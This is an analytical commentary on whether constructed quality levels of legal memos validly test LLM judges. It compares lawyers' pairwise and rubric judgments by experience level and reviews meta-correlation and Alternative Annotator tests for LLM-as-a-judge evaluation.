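In 66.2% of comparisons, a lawyer chose the level that most of the other lawyers had chosen for the same task and pairing (95% interval 61.8% to 70.7%). The win rate stayed between 66.1% and 67.5% when any one lawyer was left out, so no single lawyer was responsible for the overall result.

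The 66.2% agreement rate adds little to the win rate as evidence of a shared standard, because a shared lean towards the higher level would be enough to produce it. If each lawyer independently picked the higher level 66.9% of the time, a lawyer would agree with the majority of 16 colleagues about 64% of the time.

The lawyers also nearly always read different memos. With 50 memos per level, only three judgments repeated an earlier pair, which is too few to estimate how often two lawyers would agree about the same two memos.

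Rubric scoring produced more overlap, with several lawyers scoring the same memo in 206 cases. Their scores had a moderate reliability of 0.442. The lawyers therefore agreed to some extent on how many points a memo deserved, but those points had little to do with its constructed level.

### What does disagreement with the constructed order mean?

When an evaluator disagrees with the constructed order, the evaluator or the label may be wrong, or both may be right about different things. Tang and Qu similarly point out that a sentence pair used to test grammar may still be valid if most speakers reject the intended sentence, because dialect or the way the question was asked may explain their choice.

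The rubrics may measure something different. When Yang and colleagues compared memos from different levels on individual criteria that award points, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Excellent memos got more points than good ones in 13.3% of comparisons and fewer in 11.1%. The rubric for the change-of-control task has only three criteria. If they award points for finding the right provisions, a competent intermediate memo can earn full marks, and an excellent one can't earn more by explaining the consequences better.

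GPT-5.4's scores suggest that some labels may be wrong. Using the same rubrics, GPT-5.4 gave memos labelled intermediate, good and excellent an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 positive points, but deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material. The excellent memos therefore had the lowest net score, at 7.3. Without the deductions, the share of tasks on which excellent memos scored above intermediate ones rose from 37% to 83%.

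Longer memos have more room for mistakes. If GPT-5.4's deductions were fair, some "excellent" memos may not deserve the label. But removing deductions barely changed the lawyers' results (from 57% to 63% for the same pairing), so either GPT-5.4 found faults that the lawyers missed or it penalised things that weren't faults. An expert would have to check the deductions to find out which.

### The most experienced lawyers

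The pairwise win rate was lowest among the lawyers with the most experience:

| Years of experience | Lawyers | Task evaluations | Pairwise win rate | Rubric win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 3 | 33 | 74.6% | 64.9% |
| 4–7 | 14 | 212 | 74.3% | 55.5% |
| 8–11 | 15 | 361 | 67.5% | 55.5% |
| 12–15 | 7 | 153 | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| 16–19 | 3 | 89 | 63.7% | 55.0% |
| 20 or more | 7 | 162 | 55.7% | 50.6% |

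A task evaluation is a set of three comparisons or three rubric scores, so the senior lawyers' 55.7% win rate comes from roughly 240 comparisons by seven people. If those comparisons were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 49% to 62%. But judgments by the same lawyer tend to be alike, and the published interval for all 51 lawyers is about twice as wide as it would be if their votes were independent. Widening the senior lawyers' interval by the same factor gives about 43% to 68%, which includes the overall win rate of 66.9%.

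The drop could therefore be due to chance, though the table as a whole makes this less likely. Win rates fall with experience across the six groups, except for one neighbouring pair that is out of order. If the groups were in random order, a decline this regular would appear about once in 120 times. This figure is only a rough guide, because some groups are tiny and nobody predicted the pattern in advance.

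If the decline is real, the senior lawyers may have been worse judges of these memos, perhaps because they worked faster. Across all lawyers, the win rate was 64.9% for evaluations faster than the median and 70.8% for the rest. Yang and colleagues don't report speed by experience, so the speed explanation is untested.

It's also possible that the senior lawyers were right and the labels wrong. A lawyer who has reviewed junior colleagues' memos for decades may notice that the extra analysis in an "excellent" memo is padding. The senior lawyers' 55.7% is close to the 57.0% that the length-reversal experiment implied for memos of equal length. We would expect this if they ignored length and otherwise judged like their colleagues, but also if they guessed most of the time.

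Or the experts may have wanted different qualities in a memo. A partner might prefer a short answer that a client can act on, while an associate might want every exception covered. Neither would be mistaken, but the recipe's levels would fit the associate's preference better because it rewarded completeness and nuance.

A researcher could narrow this down by giving several senior lawyers the same pairs. Two people who independently pick the higher level 55.7% of the time will agree on about 51% of pairs. If the lawyers agreed on 70%, they would share a standard that the recipe doesn't capture, and their reasons could show whether the labels are wrong. If they agreed on about 51%, they would probably be guessing or following their own tastes.

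The lawyer who judged the recipe realistic also had more than 30 years' experience. This is consistent with the senior lawyers' low win rate, because a lawyer can find the variation realistic and still not rank the memos in the intended order.

### Did the design favour pairwise comparison?

Yang and colleagues checked the levels by having GPT-5.4 compare whole memos in pairs, and then found that such comparisons recover the levels better than rubrics do. A critic could object that the check helped produce this result.

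Suppose a researcher is choosing between two recipes, with these made-up win rates:

| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe A: ask for less depth and nuance | 69% | 54% |
| Recipe B: leave out one required point | 53% | 75% |

A pairwise check would keep recipe A and reject recipe B, because B's levels look nearly the same to a judge reading for overall impression. A study using recipe A would find that pairwise comparison works better. A rubric check would keep B and lead to the opposite conclusion.

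The researchers rejected the recipes on which the pairwise judge did best, but this only partly answers the objection, because they report no equivalent check with rubrics. Some of the rejected recipes used models of different sizes. Smaller models may well leave out required points, and rubrics are designed to catch such omissions, so rubrics might have done much better on those memos.

A second reply is that most of the rubric items checked measure dimensions in the quality profile. Harvey explained the purpose of all 84 items in five randomly chosen rubrics. GPT-5.4 then matched the items to the profile's six dimensions, and the researchers checked the matches by hand. Sixty-seven items (80%) corresponded directly to one of the dimensions.

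However, most of the 67 items concerned completeness, only one of the six dimensions. An item can also match a dimension without separating the levels. For example, "Identifies the termination right" is about completeness, but it can't separate three memos that all identify it. The large share of ties suggests this happened often.

The objection therefore limits the conclusion but does not refute it. Lawyers still recovered these levels better by comparing memos than by using these rubrics. To show that pairwise comparison is better in general, a researcher would need levels chosen without favouring either format, for example by checking each candidate recipe with both formats.

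### Memos with mixed strengths

The recipe may also have helped pairwise comparison by changing all six dimensions together, since a memo that is better in every way is easy to prefer overall. In the experiment that varied the dimensions separately, GPT-5.4's win rate was 58% with pairwise comparison and 45% with rubrics. This 13-point advantage was 3 points smaller than the advantage on adjacent levels of the original memos (95% interval from 9 points smaller to 3 points larger). Varying the dimensions separately therefore didn't clearly shrink the advantage, but a moderate reduction is still possible.

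GPT-5.4 was the only evaluator in this experiment. Using rubrics, it scored the wrong level higher slightly more often than the right one, as it had on the original memos. Much of the 13-point advantage may therefore come from how GPT-5.4 applies rubrics. The lawyers' rubric win rate was above 50%, so they might have shown a smaller advantage.

The labels are harder to defend here too. A profile's level was its average grade, which treats all six dimensions as equally important. A memo from the lower group could be excellent on precision, while the higher-group memo it was compared with was only intermediate on precision but better on the other dimensions. If a task depends on the exact wording of an indemnity clause, a lawyer could reasonably prefer the lower-group memo.

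### Do constructed levels rank evaluators as people do?

A researcher who tests evaluators on constructed levels usually wants to know which evaluator will work best on ordinary text. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, tested this for automatic metrics, which are programs that score a text by comparing it with a reference answer:

1. An LLM rewrites reference texts at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase (0) to severe fabrication (5).
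2. Each metric scores the damaged texts, and the researchers correlate its scores with the intended quality order.
3. The same metric scores real outputs that people have rated, and the researchers correlate its scores with the human ratings.
4. The researchers correlate the two lists of results across metrics.

The final figure, the meta-correlation, is 1 if the damaged texts rank the metrics exactly as human ratings do and around 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The researchers used 28 versions of seven metrics and had three LLMs damage the texts, with and without examples in the prompt.

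The results depended heavily on the task. For questions about regional knowledge in Czech and Slovak, the meta-correlation ranged from 0.77 to 0.96. For news summaries, it was 0.83 with one LLM and prompt but only 0.04 with another. For English-to-Czech translation, it was between 0.28 and 0.49. Eigler and colleagues suggest that translation systems for this language pair are hard to rank because they are all so good.

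A high meta-correlation can also be misleading. Czech-to-Ukrainian translation reached 0.95, partly because the standard version of one metric, ROUGE, discards most Cyrillic letters. ROUGE therefore failed on both kinds of text, which made the two rankings look more alike.

The sizes of the correlations differed even where the rankings matched. On the Czech questions, the simplest version of BLEU, a metric that counts overlapping words, had a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings but only 0.09 with one LLM's damage levels. For chrF, which compares short strings of letters, the figures were 0.66 and 0.51. Both tests ranked chrF above BLEU, but the one using damaged texts made BLEU look nearly useless.

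These metrics compare a text with a reference, so the figures probably don't carry over to LLM judges of legal memos. Still, the variation between tasks is a reason to be careful about generalizing from one kind of text to another. Pairwise comparison beat rubrics on constructed memos, but nobody has shown that it would also beat them on memos that differ for ordinary reasons.

### When can a model replace a human judge?

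Recovering the constructed order isn't the only way to assess an LLM judge. In Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, the standard is a group of people, and the test is whether the model represents the group about as well as one of its members does. It works like this:

1. At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them, and so does the model.
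2. Leave out one person. For each item, measure how well that person's label agrees with the others' labels, and how well the model's label does.
3. Let *f* be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and *h* the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. The model beats this person if *f* is significantly greater than *h* − ε. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the model is, and the suggested value is 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
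5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

A model can "beat" a person on this test despite doing slightly worse. Suppose that on 100 pairs of memos, the model agrees better with the other lawyers on 15, the left-out lawyer agrees better on 20, and they tie on 65. Then *f* is 0.80 and *h* is 0.85, but with an ε of 0.2 the model still wins comfortably.

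Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets with some form of prompting. No model passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare pairs of chatbot answers. MT-Bench is also the dataset most like a separation check. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old, so current ones might pass.

The original test needs people who label overlapping sets of items, which is often impractical with busy experts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a fixed group of people but still requires three human labels per item. It repeatedly draws three labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. Among newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, 35.3% of the combinations of model and dataset passed with step-by-step prompting, and 47.3% passed with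 the best prompt for each.

Neither test works on the lawyers' comparisons because almost no pair of memos has two or more human verdicts. Treating all memos of the same task and level as interchangeable would supply enough verdicts, but the lawyers would still agree too rarely. They agreed in 55.3% of cases, which is about 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Omar and colleagues recommend at least 0.2, and in their simulations a model that answered at random began to pass once agreement fell below 0.1.

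A model can also pass while misrepresenting a minority of the raters. On a dataset of conversations rated for safety, four models passed when all the raters were pooled, but only one passed in every one of 13 demographic groups. Pooling could likewise hide a model's disagreement with seven senior lawyers among 51, so a researcher who cares about their standard should test the model against them separately.

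These tests also cannot detect errors that the model shares with people. Because the higher-level memo is almost always longer, a program that only counted words would agree with a randomly chosen lawyer about two thirds of the time. If lawyers reading the same memos agreed with each other only 55.3% of the time, the program would represent the group better than a typical lawyer does, and it would pass the tests given enough pairs of memos.
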